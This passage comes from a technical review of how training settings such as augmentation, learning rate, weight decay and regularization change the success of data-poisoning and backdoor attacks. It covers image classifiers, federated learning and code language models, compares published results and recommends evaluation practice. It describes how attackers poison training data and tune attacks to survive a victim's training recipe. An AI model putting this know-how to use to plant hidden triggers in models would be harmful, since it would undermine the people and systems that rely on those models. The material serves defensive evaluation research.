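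Schwarzschild and colleagues included Witches' Brew in the benchmark they built after their reruns. The benchmark limits pixel changes to 8/255 and augments all images, including the altered ones. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 images, and the result is an average over three victim networks. For transfer learning, the victim trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them altered. The benchmark's table also includes Bullseye Polytope, a later relative of Convex Polytope.

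| Attack | From scratch | Transfer, network known | Transfer, network unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 1.33% | 22% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 0.67% | 33% | 7% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 1.00% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 2.67% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 2.33% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Witches' Brew | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |

Witches' Brew was the only attack to succeed in more than 3% of trials when the network was trained from scratch. Its 26% success rate is the average of 45% on ResNet-18, the network the attacker had prepared for, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark themselves and got 29.67%, differing only on MobileNetV2. When they designed the poisoned images using all three architectures, the average rose to 40.67%. Success on ResNet-18 fell from 91% in their own test to 45% in the benchmark, but this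 can't be attributed to the recipe alone, because the benchmark also halves the permitted pixel changes.

One appendix table gives lower transfer results for the four older attacks than the main table does, such as 16% instead of 22% for Feature Collision with a known network. A separate appendix experiment repeats the main table's values. The attacks were weak at this poison count by either set of values, but Feature Collision improved with more altered images, reaching 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. Few real attackers could alter 250 images, since that is every image of one class in this training set.

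The benchmark's ranking also changes with the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and Witches' Brew in 32%. Each attack had only 25 trials, too few to tell which is stronger.

Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on a model whose training recipe they couldn't see. They altered 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, with a generous limit of 32/255 on the change to each pixel value. They then uploaded the dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains models for customers. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions for the target image in all five training runs, but it was the top prediction in only one. This test is closer to a real attack than any result with a known recipe, though it covers a single target.

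Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger attack by Souri and colleagues, uses the same gradient matching and augmentation during design, with a trigger that works on many images. The clean ResNet-18 models reached 92.3% accuracy, well above Schwarzschild and colleagues' result without augmentation, which suggests that the victim models were trained with crops and flips. Souri and colleagues then added mixup, a stronger form of augmentation that blends pairs of training images and their labels. The ASR fell from 85% to 70%, and accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

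The Sleeper Agent paper also retested two of the older attacks on networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the training images altered and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Averaged over three networks, the attack success rate was 4.1% for the Hidden Trigger Backdoor and 3.7% for the Clean-Label Backdoor, compared with 80.5% for Sleeper Agent. These results support the 2021 findings with a larger perturbation limit and 1,000 test images per model. The support is not fully independent, because Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein worked on both papers.

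Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, retested seven clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, again with 1% of the images altered and a limit of 16/255. The Clean-Label Backdoor had an ASR of 23% and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor 75%, far above Souri and colleagues' figures of 2.8% and 3.5% for the same network. Part of the difference comes from the measurement. Yu and colleagues describe 10% as the lowest possible ASR because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. If the model still puts all of those in the target class, an ASR of 23% corresponds to (23 − 10)/90, or 14%, on the other images. The same correction only reduces 75% to 72%, so it can't explain the Hidden Trigger result. The two teams also adapted the attacks differently. Yu and colleagues applied the pixel limit to the trigger at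 test time as well, which rules out a solid patch. Neither team's figure for an attack should be taken as its general success rate under standard training.

The two teams' results agree more closely on stronger augmentation. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an augmentation method meant as a defence reduced the success rates of all seven attacks to between 17% and 30%. Sleeper Agent fell from 61% to 27%, a much larger drop than with mixup in Souri and colleagues' test. Yu and colleagues' own attack fell from 93% to 40%, but reached 66% when they included the augmentation in its design. The clean models were already 93% accurate, so the basic recipe probably included crops and flips, and the drops likely reflect augmentation beyond a standard recipe. Evaluators should report results for standard and stronger augmentation separately.

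### Augmentation in brain-signal data

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs, and augmentation can work differently on other data. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) attacked models that classify electrical brain signals recorded from the scalp, which can let a person control a computer or a wheelchair. The trigger was a regular series of weak pulses added to the signal. The attackers put it into 5% of the training recordings and changed the labels of those recordings. The victim then trained a model on recordings from several people and used it on someone new.

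Jiang and colleagues tested four kinds of augmentation (adding noise, rescaling the signal, shifting its frequencies and weakening some channels) on four datasets and three networks. They concluded that augmentation generally gave no significant protection. For randomly chosen recordings, the ASR rose in 27 of the 48 combinations and fell in 21, and its average rose from 59% without augmentation to 64% with it.

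Some individual changes were large, although the average doesn't show them. With frequency shifts, DeepCNN's ASR fell from 79.0% to 48.6% on one dataset and from 61.6% to 34.4% on another. ShallowCNN, a smaller network, became easier to attack on three of the four datasets, whichever augmentation the victim used. On one of them, its ASR rose from 33.1% to between 61.8% and 70.3%. Testing only one network with one kind of augmentation could have made augmentation look like either a strong defence or a strong boost to the attack.

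Several features of this experiment helped the trigger survive. The pulses started at a random time in each recording, so the model couldn't depend on their position. The labels were changed too, so learning the pulses helped the model fit the altered examples. Most importantly, the victim trained on the augmented recordings together with the originals, so every trigger remained in the training set undamaged. In the usual recipe for images, a new random crop replaces the original each time. Jiang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about adding augmented copies, but little evidence about replacing the originals. Anyone who reruns an attack with augmentation should state whether they added copies or replaced the originals, and whether they also augmented the altered examples.

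## Changing learning rate, training length and weight decay

Retraining under a standard recipe can show that an attack depended on its original settings, but it usually changes several of them at once. To find out which one mattered, an evaluator can run a sweep, retraining the model several times and changing only one setting. A sweep misses effects that appear only when two settings change together. A joint search over all the settings can find these effects, but its results are much harder to interpret.

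### Running a sweep

A sweep changes one part of the recipe r in ASR(D, r, s) and keeps the poisoned dataset D and the seed s fixed. Keeping D fixed means altering the same images in every run, not just the same number of images. Keeping s fixed gives every run the same initial weights. One seed might still happen to suit one of the tested values, so the evaluator should repeat the sweep with several seeds and compare runs that share a seed.

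Useful learning rates and weight decays can differ by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to make each value about three times the one before (0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and so on). The range should include the standard value and extend far enough on both sides for clean accuracy to drop.

Changing one training setting often changes something else. The 200-epoch recipe of Tajalli and colleagues cuts the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Someone who wants a 100-epoch version can stop at epoch 100, before the network has trained at a low rate, or move the cuts to epochs 50 and 75. These two versions may give different results. Similarly, halving the batch size doubles the number of updates per epoch.

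Learning rate and weight decay also interact. With plain SGD, each update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L,

where w is a weight, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and ∇L the gradient of the loss. Each step shrinks the weight by a fraction ηλ, so lowering the learning rate also weakens the weight decay. Take η = 0.1, λ = 0.0002 and 500 steps per epoch. After 100 epochs, a weight that no training example reinforces has shrunk to (1 − 0.00002)^50,000, or about 37% of its original size. With η = 0.01 it keeps about 90%. (Momentum of 0.9 makes the shrinkage roughly ten times faster in both cases.) An evaluator who sweeps the learning rate should therefore say whether λ or the product ηλ stayed constant.

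### Plotting clean accuracy beside ASR

ASR alone doesn't show whether a setting affects the backdoor specifically or everything the model learns. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) studies an attack without a trigger on models that several organisations train jointly. With the number of epochs fixed, a higher learning rate raised both ASR and clean accuracy. The models with low learning rates had probably not finished learning either task, so the result doesn't show that a high learning rate makes a fully trained model more vulnerable. In the same study, larger batches lowered clean accuracy, but ASR showed no clear trend.

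Batch size mattered much more in a study of language models that summarize computer code. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered 0.05% of the training examples, or five of the 10,000 in their usual training set. For the CodeT5 model, the ASR was above 30% with a batch size of 1 and zero with larger batches. Training length may explain part of this difference, since a batch size of 1 gives 10,000 updates per epoch and a batch size of 32 gives only 313. They also measured the quality of summaries for ordinary code and how often ordinary code set off the backdoor.

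A change in the learning rate can also help an attack even when nobody presents it as part of the attack. In horizontal federated learning, many participants train copies of one model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. An attacker controls some participants but not the honest ones' learning rate. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, found that in the original experiments with the A3FL attack, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. They repeated the experiment with a constant rate of 0.02 and changed nothing else. After the attack ended, the backdoor's success rate was about 42% lower than in the original setup, and the time it stayed above 50% fell by up to 79%.

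The sudden drop was therefore a favourable setting in the sense used here. But the constant rate also reduced clean accuracy by up to 9.7%, which a developer might not accept. The comparison shows that A3FL's reported strength depended on the schedule. It doesn't show how strong the attack would be under the best schedule for the honest task.

To check whether a setting lowers the ASR only by making the model less accurate, one can plot each run's ASR against its clean accuracy and compare runs with similar accuracy. If so, the setting's points will lie on the same curve as those of other, equally inaccurate models.

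### When the attacker picks the learning rate

An attacker who fine-tunes a model and publishes it can use a sweep to improve the attack. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who downloads a face recognition model, fine-tunes it on photos of one outsider and uploads it again. The model then identifies the outsider as a registered user. This attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor as defined here. Its ASR is the share of the outsider's photos that the model misidentifies this way.

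At a learning rate of 0.00001, fine-tuning on three image datasets barely changed the model, so it kept its accuracy and the attack mostly failed. Rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 gave fairly stable and good results on both accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). At 0.005 the ASR could be very high, but the model became much less accurate on ordinary images. The main experiments used 0.0005.

This choice of learning rate is fair because the attacker does the fine-tuning. It can also be made quickly, since each attack took between 85 and 137 seconds and trying ten learning rates would take less than 25 minutes. If the attacker only supplied data, a result at a learning rate of 0.0005 would be weak evidence about a victim who trains at 0.00001.

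### Backdoor learning curves

Sweeps show that a setting matters but not why. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, offer an explanation based on how quickly a model learns the altered examples as they gain influence. They call their approach incremental learning. The model's weights minimise

L(D_tr, w) + βL(P_tr, w) + λΩ(w).

The first term is the loss on the clean training data and the second is the loss on the altered examples. The number β sets how much the altered examples count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). The last term is a penalty on complexity, usually the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets its strength.

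For each β, the best weights are w*(β). The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, counted against the attacker's chosen label, as β rises. A curve that falls steeply at the start belongs to a model that learns the backdoor easily. Its initial slope is

dL/dβ = −∇L(P_ts) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(P_tr),

where P_ts is the set of triggered test images and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective, which measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction. The gradient on the altered training examples gives the direction in which they push the weights. H⁻¹ determines how far the weights move in response, and the gradient on the triggered test images determines how much that movement helps the attacker.

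Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0).

A value near 0 means the model hardly starts to learn the backdoor, and a value near 1 means it learns the backdoor very fast. For example, a slope of −1 gives θ = 0.5 and a slope of −10 gives θ = 0.94.

The formula also shows how regularization, which uses penalties to keep a model simple, can weaken a backdoor more than the main task. A penalty on squared weights adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. Suppose the clean data give a curvature of 10 in a direction that matters for the main task, but only 0.1 in the direction used to detect the trigger, because ordinary images rarely vary there. Raising 2λ from 0.01 to 1 increases the curvature from 10.01 to 11 in the first direction and from 0.11 to 1.1 in the second. The same push then moves the weights 9% less in the first direction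 and 90% less in the second.

Cinà and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell two classes apart, using 1,500 training images and altering 10% of them. They tried many values of the regularization strength λ and found some that kept clean accuracy high while the backdoor mostly failed. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, the best results came from combining strong regularization with a kernel setting that kept the boundary smooth. They confirmed this by retraining that classifier on poisoned data with each combination of settings.

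The safe region shrank when the attacker used a larger or more visible trigger, so a defender can't rely on one value of λ against every attack. The findings for linear classifiers are unclear. Cinà and colleagues write that the safe region for these classifiers consists of weakly regularized models, but their learning curves suggest the opposite, and they advise developers to regularize as much as possible.

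For neural networks, they varied the number of epochs instead of λ. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and used a faint pattern across the image as the trigger. With 5% of the images altered, training ResNet-18 for 50 epochs instead of 10 raised the ASR from 41.6% to 52.6% and clean accuracy from 95.9% to 97.4%.

The exact slope is unstable for deep networks, so they estimated it by comparing the loss at β = 0 with the loss at a small positive β. At β = 0.01, their estimates were θ = 0.9955 for 10 epochs and 0.9986 for 50. The rescaling maps all steep slopes to values near 1, so these close estimates correspond to slopes of about −141 and −455. Giving the altered images 1% of their full weight lowered the loss on triggered images by about 1.4 with 10 epochs and by about 4.5 with 50.

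Training length had a much smaller effect on ASR when more images were altered. At a poison rate of 15%, training for 50 epochs instead of 10 raised ResNet-18's ASR only from 88.0% to 88.9%. A sweep run only at that rate would suggest that training length hardly matters. The effects of changing training settings are easiest to see in the transition zone, where attack success climbs from near zero to near certain, so evaluators should choose a poison count in that range.

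### Other kinds of regularization

Regularization doesn't always weaken a backdoor. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested four regularization methods on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to recognise five types of flower. The trigger was a black square. They replaced 10% of the target class with relabelled images of other flowers, which made up about 2% of the training set. They trained ten models for each method and target class, keeping the other settings unchanged, and also trained models with no added regularization.

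The most effective method, soft nearest neighbours loss, trains the network to produce similar internal features for images of the same class. It lowered the average ASR from 82% to 51%, with only a marginal drop in clean accuracy. Its results varied considerably more between runs than those of the other methods, so a developer who trains once can't count on getting the average reduction. The ASR fell less with contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes other pairs apart, and with logit squeezing, which penalises large output scores.

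The fourth method, Manifold Mixup, trains the network on blends of its internal features for two images. It had no effect on clean accuracy, and Truong and colleagues don't list it among the methods that lowered the average ASR. They conclude that regularization usually reduces backdoor success but can have no effect or raise it slightly. Mixup on the images themselves did weaken Sleeper Agent in Souri and colleagues' tests, so two methods with similar names and aims can have different effects on different attacks.

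These results come from one dataset, one trigger and one network, a limitation that Abad and colleagues also pointed out in a 2023 study of backdoor triggers. Each run also used a new random choice of altered images, which is a good way to estimate an average but mixes the effect of the images with that of the random seed.

### Training for 450 epochs instead of 90

More training can undo the protection that regularization gives. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, adds a penalty to the loss that discourages the network from reacting strongly to small changes in the pixels:

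L + κ‖∇ₓL‖².

Here ∇ₓL measures how much the loss changes when each pixel changes, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. A backdoor needs a small trigger to have a large effect on the output, and the penalty discourages this kind of sensitivity. The penalty also makes the training data harder to fit, and clean accuracy fell whenever κ increased.

Granziol trained 110-layer networks from scratch on CIFAR images, with an L-shaped trigger. Crops and flips alone were not an effective defence, but when Granziol combined them with the penalty, the attacker needed a much higher poison rate to succeed. It isn't clear whether the crops damaged the trigger. The listed code adds the trigger after augmentation, which would leave every trigger whole. But Granziol reports that traces of the trigger appeared in different positions when augmentation was on, as if the crops had moved it.

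The table compares two training lengths, with augmentation and a poison rate of 2%. All results are in per cent.

| Penalty strength κ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | ASR, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | ASR, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

With the strongest penalty, training for 450 epochs instead of 90 raised the ASR from 6.63% to 70.68%. Granziol describes the accompanying gain in clean accuracy as about 2%, but the values differ by 3.9 percentage points. The paper's conclusion describes networks trained with both the penalty and augmentation as immune to data poisoning, but the near-immunity to this attack at 90 epochs did not persist at 450.

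At a clean accuracy of about 79%, however, training five times as long made almost no difference to the backdoor. The 90-epoch model with κ = 30,000 had an ASR of 72.0%, and the 450-epoch model with κ = 100,000 had an ASR of 70.7%. At an ASR of 82%, the longer training gave 1.4 points more clean accuracy, which slightly supports Granziol's view that longer training improves the trade-off. The large jump in the last row therefore occurred mostly because the 90-epoch model had not finished learning, and continued training improved both the backdoor and the main task.

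The comparison also didn't hold the poisoned data fixed. In this experiment, the attacker works inside the training pipeline, and the program randomly chooses whether to add the trigger each time it loads an image. At a 2% chance per epoch, 84% of the images outside the target class carry the trigger at least once in 90 epochs (1 − 0.98^90), and nearly all do in 450. Longer training therefore exposed the network to the trigger more often and on more distinct images. An attacker who only supplies data can't add this variety, because the same 2% of images stay altered throughout. Granziol also ran tests with a fixed selection and found slightly lower attack success, but those used 90 epochs and no augmentation, so they don't show how much of the rise from 6.63% to 70.68% would remain with fixed data.

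### Weight decay alone

There is little evidence on the effect of weight decay alone. No experiment in this section changes only the weight decay of a deep image network trained from scratch and reports both ASR and clean accuracy.

The λ in Cinà and colleagues' simple classifiers is the closest match to weight decay, because a penalty on squared weights has the same effect under plain SGD. But those classifiers have a single best solution, unlike deep networks. Many deep networks, including ResNets, also use batch normalization, which rescales their internal signals. Shrinking the weights before a batch normalization layer hardly changes the output, and mainly makes later updates larger relative to the weights. Weight decay then acts partly like a higher learning rate, so the argument about curvature may not carry over to deep networks.

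Truong and colleagues did not test a penalty on squared weights and left that and the choice of optimizer to future work. Granziol shows that the pixel penalty is equivalent to a stronger penalty on squared weights in linear regression, but not in the nonlinear models the theory covers. Lachnit and Karame study weight decay among other settings, but their attackers can manipulate model updates as well as data, so the results may not apply to an attacker who only supplies data.

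A paper's unusually low weight decay may have helped its attack, but this needs testing. Testing five weight decay values, including zero and the standard value, with three seeds each takes 15 runs. If the attack success rate falls well before clean accuracy does as weight decay increases, the attack depended on weak weight decay. If the two fall together, a victim couldn't have used stronger weight decay without harming the model.

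### Frozen and learned features

A recipe may also affect backdoors by determining whether the network can learn new features. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse this with a model small enough to solve exactly. It is a single artificial neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c,

that separates two classes of normally distributed data by the sign of f. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, adds a trigger of strength α to those examples and changes their labels. The first term of f is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to one particular feature of the input, whose direction is u.

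With frozen features, the model can't use the squared term to detect the trigger. The altered examples tilt the linear part towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test input lies a distance α further along that direction, so the effect on the output is proportional to πα². To keep the effect the same with fewer altered examples, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

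With learned features, u points in the trigger's direction, so the coefficient b grows in proportion to πα². This coefficient multiplies the square of the trigger's displacement, which is proportional to α². The effect is therefore proportional to πα⁴, and keeping it constant as π shrinks only requires α to grow in proportion to π^(−1/4).

An attacker with 100 times fewer altered examples therefore needs a trigger 100^(1/2) = 10 times stronger against frozen features, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger against learned ones. For a model with 93% clean accuracy and an attacker who wants an ASR of 90%, the paper's formulas for small π show how far the trigger must shift the input. At π = 1%, the required shift is about 25 times the data's normal variation in that direction if the features are frozen, and about 6 times if they are learned. At π = 0.01%, it is about 250 times for frozen features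 and 19 times for learned ones.

Seddik and Seddik found exponents close to these in simulations. For the image datasets, they used 10,000 artificial examples drawn to match the averages and variation of the real images, not the real images themselves. They also report that an ordinary neural network needed a weaker trigger when it learned its features than when its features stayed almost fixed.

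Clean accuracy matters in these comparisons too. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with π = 1% and α = 1, the ASR was 97% with learned features and 15% with frozen ones, but clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85% respectively. The two models had equal clean accuracy, 93%, only on the purely synthetic data. There, with π = 1% and α = 5, the ASR was 70% with learned features and 33% with frozen ones.

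The theory only partly explains why Souly and colleagues could backdoor language models of every size with 250 documents. The poison rate fell by a factor of about 22 between their smallest and largest models. The theory would require the trigger to be about 2.2 times stronger for the largest model if features are learned, compared with 4.7 times if they are frozen. The finding is compatible with the theory if the trigger was already stronger than necessary for the small models, although it is hard to say what strength means for a phrase.

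The theory can't show which learning rate is safer, because it has no learning rate or number of epochs. Seddik and Seddik instead calculate the exact weights that minimise the loss. In a real network, a very low learning rate and a short run may leave pre-trained features almost unchanged, which would resemble the frozen case. But a low rate with many more steps can move the features as far as a higher rate would, and the theory gives no threshold between the two cases.

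Attacks with visible triggers and changed labels may need stronger triggers when the victim trains only the last layer. Training more layers can instead weaken attacks aimed at a particular set of frozen features, as Saha and colleagues found with theirs. To test whether the learning rate matters because it changes the features, an evaluator can record how far the network's features on ordinary images move during training and check whether the ASR follows that distance or the learning rate itself.

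## Searching all the training settings together

A sweep that changes one setting at a time can miss the combination that determines whether an attack works. In the invented example below, an evaluator trained a victim model with every combination of two learning rates and two weight decays and measured the ASR each time.

| | Weak weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 90% | 85% |
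| High learning rate | 88% | 10% |

Sweeping each setting separately from the top left corner gives drops of 2 and 5 points. If these effects added up, changing both settings would leave an ASR of 83%, but the true value is 10%. Statisticians call this departure from addition an interaction. *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (2024), a study of fault-detection networks, makes the general point that changing settings from their defaults gives no information about recipes far from the default and tuned values.

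Training settings also interact in real attacks. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) trained federated classifiers on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The backdoor worked across a range of learning rates with batches of 256 images, but needed a very low rate, such as 0.01, with batches of 64. A learning-rate sweep at one batch size would therefore have poorly predicted the results at the other.

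Federated attackers can also gain from tuning their own participants' settings together. When Lachnit and Karame picked the best value of each attacker setting separately, the A3FL attack had an average ASR of 52.5% against the FoolsGold defence. Searching the settings jointly raised it to 72.8%. For the three other pairs of attack and defence that they highlight, the joint search added less than two points, so the size of an interaction between settings is hard to guess in advance.

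Trying every combination of settings quickly takes too much compute. Nine settings with only three values each make 19,683 combinations. Search programs instead train a few hundred models and use the results so far to choose which combination to try next.

### How Mithridates works

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed their method, Mithridates, for engineers who want to know how easily their training could pick up a backdoor but don't know which attack to expect. The engineer plants a test backdoor that is deliberately easy to learn in their own data, using a random pattern that covers 5% of the input and a changed label. In a CIFAR-10 image, the pattern covers about 154 of the 3,072 colour values.

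An attacker would have no good reason to use a trigger this large, because a patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned model. The size also makes the backdoor easy to learn, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reason that a recipe will need more altered examples to learn a realistic backdoor than to learn this one. This is an assumption, though they tested it on four other attacks.

The engineer next trains models at increasing poison rates and plots the ASR. The resistance point is the poison rate at which the curve stops getting steeper and begins to level off. For simplicity, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the poison rate at which the ASR is midway between its lowest and highest values. The attacker must alter more of the data when a recipe has a higher resistance point.

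Their printed formula doesn't quite match this description. It takes half the difference between the highest and lowest ASR, but the midpoint is half their sum. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ASR is about 10% when the test includes images of the target class. The formula then gives 45% instead of 55%, which makes little difference on a steep curve. On a task with two equally common classes, the lowest ASR is about 50%, so the midpoint is 75%. The formula gives 25%, which is below the lowest point on the curve. The midpoint is therefore the better choice for anyone reusing the method.

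To find a better recipe, the engineer has to weigh resistance against accuracy. One way is to search for the recipe that maximises

α · A_clean − (1 − α) · A_backdoor,

where A_clean is the clean accuracy and A_backdoor is the ASR of the test backdoor. The weight α depends on how much accuracy the engineer would give up:

α = Δ_backdoor / (Δ_clean + Δ_backdoor).

Suppose the engineer would accept a 3-point loss of clean accuracy to lower ASR by 100 points. Then α = 100/103, or about 0.971. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give 0.967.) Losing 3 points of accuracy lowers the score by 0.971 × 3 = 2.91, and removing the backdoor raises it by 0.0291 × 100 = 2.91, so the two cancel out. A recipe that removes the backdoor and loses less than 3 points of accuracy scores better than the original.

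Some search programs can optimize both clean accuracy and ASR without combining them into one score. They return a Pareto frontier, the set of recipes for which neither can improve without making the other worse. The engineer then picks a recipe from the frontier.

The procedure alternates searches and audits, and trains 513 models for one dataset. The first search trains 99 models on clean data to find a base recipe with good accuracy. The first audit trains 27 models with that recipe, at poison rates from 0.001% to 1%, to find its resistance point. The second search trains 360 models on data poisoned at twice the resistance point, to find recipes that produce models with the same accuracy but no backdoor. The second audit trains 27 more models to find the new recipe's resistance point.

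The result of the second search depends on the poison rate. Almost any recipe looks safe when the rate is below the resistance point, but if it is far above that point, the only recipes that can resist are ones that damage the main task.

### What the search achieved

On CIFAR-10, the resistance point rose from 0.006% to 0.032% of the training set, or from 3 images to 16. Clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. The table gives results for all five datasets, with poison counts calculated from each training set's size. CelebA-Smile contains photographs of smiling and unsmiling celebrities, and the task in RTE is to decide whether one piece of text follows from another.

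| Dataset | Training examples | Base resistance point | After the search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 60,000 | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | 3.4 times |
| CelebA-Smile | 162,770 | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | 2.5 times |
| RTE | 2,490 | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) | 3.9 times |

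Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give FashionMNIST's base resistance point as 0.27% in their text but 0.035% in their table. The 0.27% figure can't be right if the search ended at 0.120%, because the search would then have made the model easier to attack. The 0.035% figure fits the reported 3.4-fold increase.

They also conclude that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are easier to poison than the simpler FashionMNIST and CelebA-Smile. This is true of the percentage of images that had to be poisoned, but ImageNet needed about as many poisoned images as CelebA-Smile and more than twice as many as FashionMNIST. Souly and colleagues' results with language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples can be a better guide than the percentage.

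The next table shows the search's results for four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made these attacks stronger than usual. For example, they let the clean-label attack, Narcissus, change each colour value by up to 32/255.

| Backdoor | Base resistance point | After the search | Increase | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 0.194% (97) | 0.588% (294) | 3.0 times | 2.5 points |
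| Clean-label | 0.018% (9) | 0.066% (33) | 3.7 times | 3.5 points |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 0.256% (128) | 0.776% (388) | 3.0 times | 3.1 points |
| One trigger with two target labels | 0.053% (27) | 0.143% (72) | 2.7 times | 3.3 points |

All four attacks needed more altered images than the test backdoor, as the method assumes. But the clean-label attack needed only nine, so the margin is small, and a future attack might beat the test backdoor. No one redesigned these attacks for the new recipe either, and Geiping and colleagues' experiments with augmentation showed how much an attacker can regain by preparing for the victim's settings.

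Larger gains in resistance came with much larger losses in accuracy. A recipe with 9.3 times the base resistance to the test backdoor reached only 74.5% clean accuracy, and one with 104 times the resistance reached 46.9%, which would be too low to be useful in practice. Accuracy can also fall in rare classes without much effect on the average. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of cat images in CIFAR-10 to 500, the settings that increased resistance also made the model worse at recognising cats.

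### Which settings mattered

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the second CIFAR-10 search to estimate each setting's share of the variation in clean accuracy and in the ASR of the test backdoor. The values below are those estimates.

| Setting | Values searched | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD, Adam, Adadelta | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Label noise | 0 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
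| Batch size | 16 to 256 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gradient noise | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Momentum | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 1 to 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay | 0.0000001 to 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three types | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | 0.58 | 0.37 |

These numbers come from functional ANOVA, which splits variance into parts due to single settings and parts due to combinations of settings. The invented example at the start of this section can be worked by hand. The average ASR is 68.25%. It is 87.5% at the low learning rate and 49% at the high one, each 19.25 points from the average, so the learning rate alone contributes 19.25² ≈ 371 to the variance. Weight decay alone contributes 20.75² ≈ 431. The total variance is about 1,134, which leaves about 333 for the interaction. The shares are therefore 0.33 for the learning rate, 0.38 for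 weight decay and 0.29 for the interaction.

A search tries only a few of the possible recipes, so functional ANOVA fits a random forest, a collection of decision trees that predicts the result of any recipe, and splits the variance of the predictions among single settings and combinations of settings. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) explains that these shares add up to one. In the table, the single settings account for only 0.37 of the variance in ASR. Rounding could change that total by at most 0.045, so combinations must account for roughly 0.6 of the variance in the forest's predictions.

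Interactions may not explain most of the real variation. The second search poisoned only about six images, so luck probably decided whether some of the models learned the backdoor. A tree can fit a lucky run by splitting on several settings in a row, and functional ANOVA then counts that luck as an interaction. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) found that models fitted this way often predict actual results poorly, which makes their importance values unreliable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report how well their forest predicted recipes it hadn't seen.

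An evaluator can check this by fitting the forest to four fifths of the recipes and predicting the results of the rest. Retraining some recipes with new seeds would show how much of the remaining error is due to chance. If two settings seem to interact, the evaluator can train models with every combination of a few values of each.

A forest isn't needed when the grid is complete. Rewolinski and colleagues propose grouping recipes that differ in only one setting, measuring the spread within each group, and then summarising the spreads. In the invented example, changing the learning rate moves the ASR by 2 points with weak weight decay and by 75 points with strong weight decay. The average is 38.5 points, but someone worried about the worst case would report 75.

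The same caution applies to a regression by Lachnit and Karame. They predicted ASR from five of the honest participants' settings, assuming that the effects are additive, and explained only 19% of the variance. Interactions between those settings can't explain much of the rest, because the data came mainly from experiments that changed one honest setting at a time. The attackers' own settings also varied, and the four attacks differed in strength.

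### Why weight decay scored only 0.01

A setting's importance score depends on the range of values searched. Weight decay was searched on a logarithmic scale, and three quarters of that range lies below 0.0001, where weight decay has little effect. The CIFAR-10 models also trained for only 10 epochs. In the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay shrank a weight to 37% of its original size in 100 epochs, but the weight would still be at about 90% after 10. The score of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence about a victim who trains for longer.

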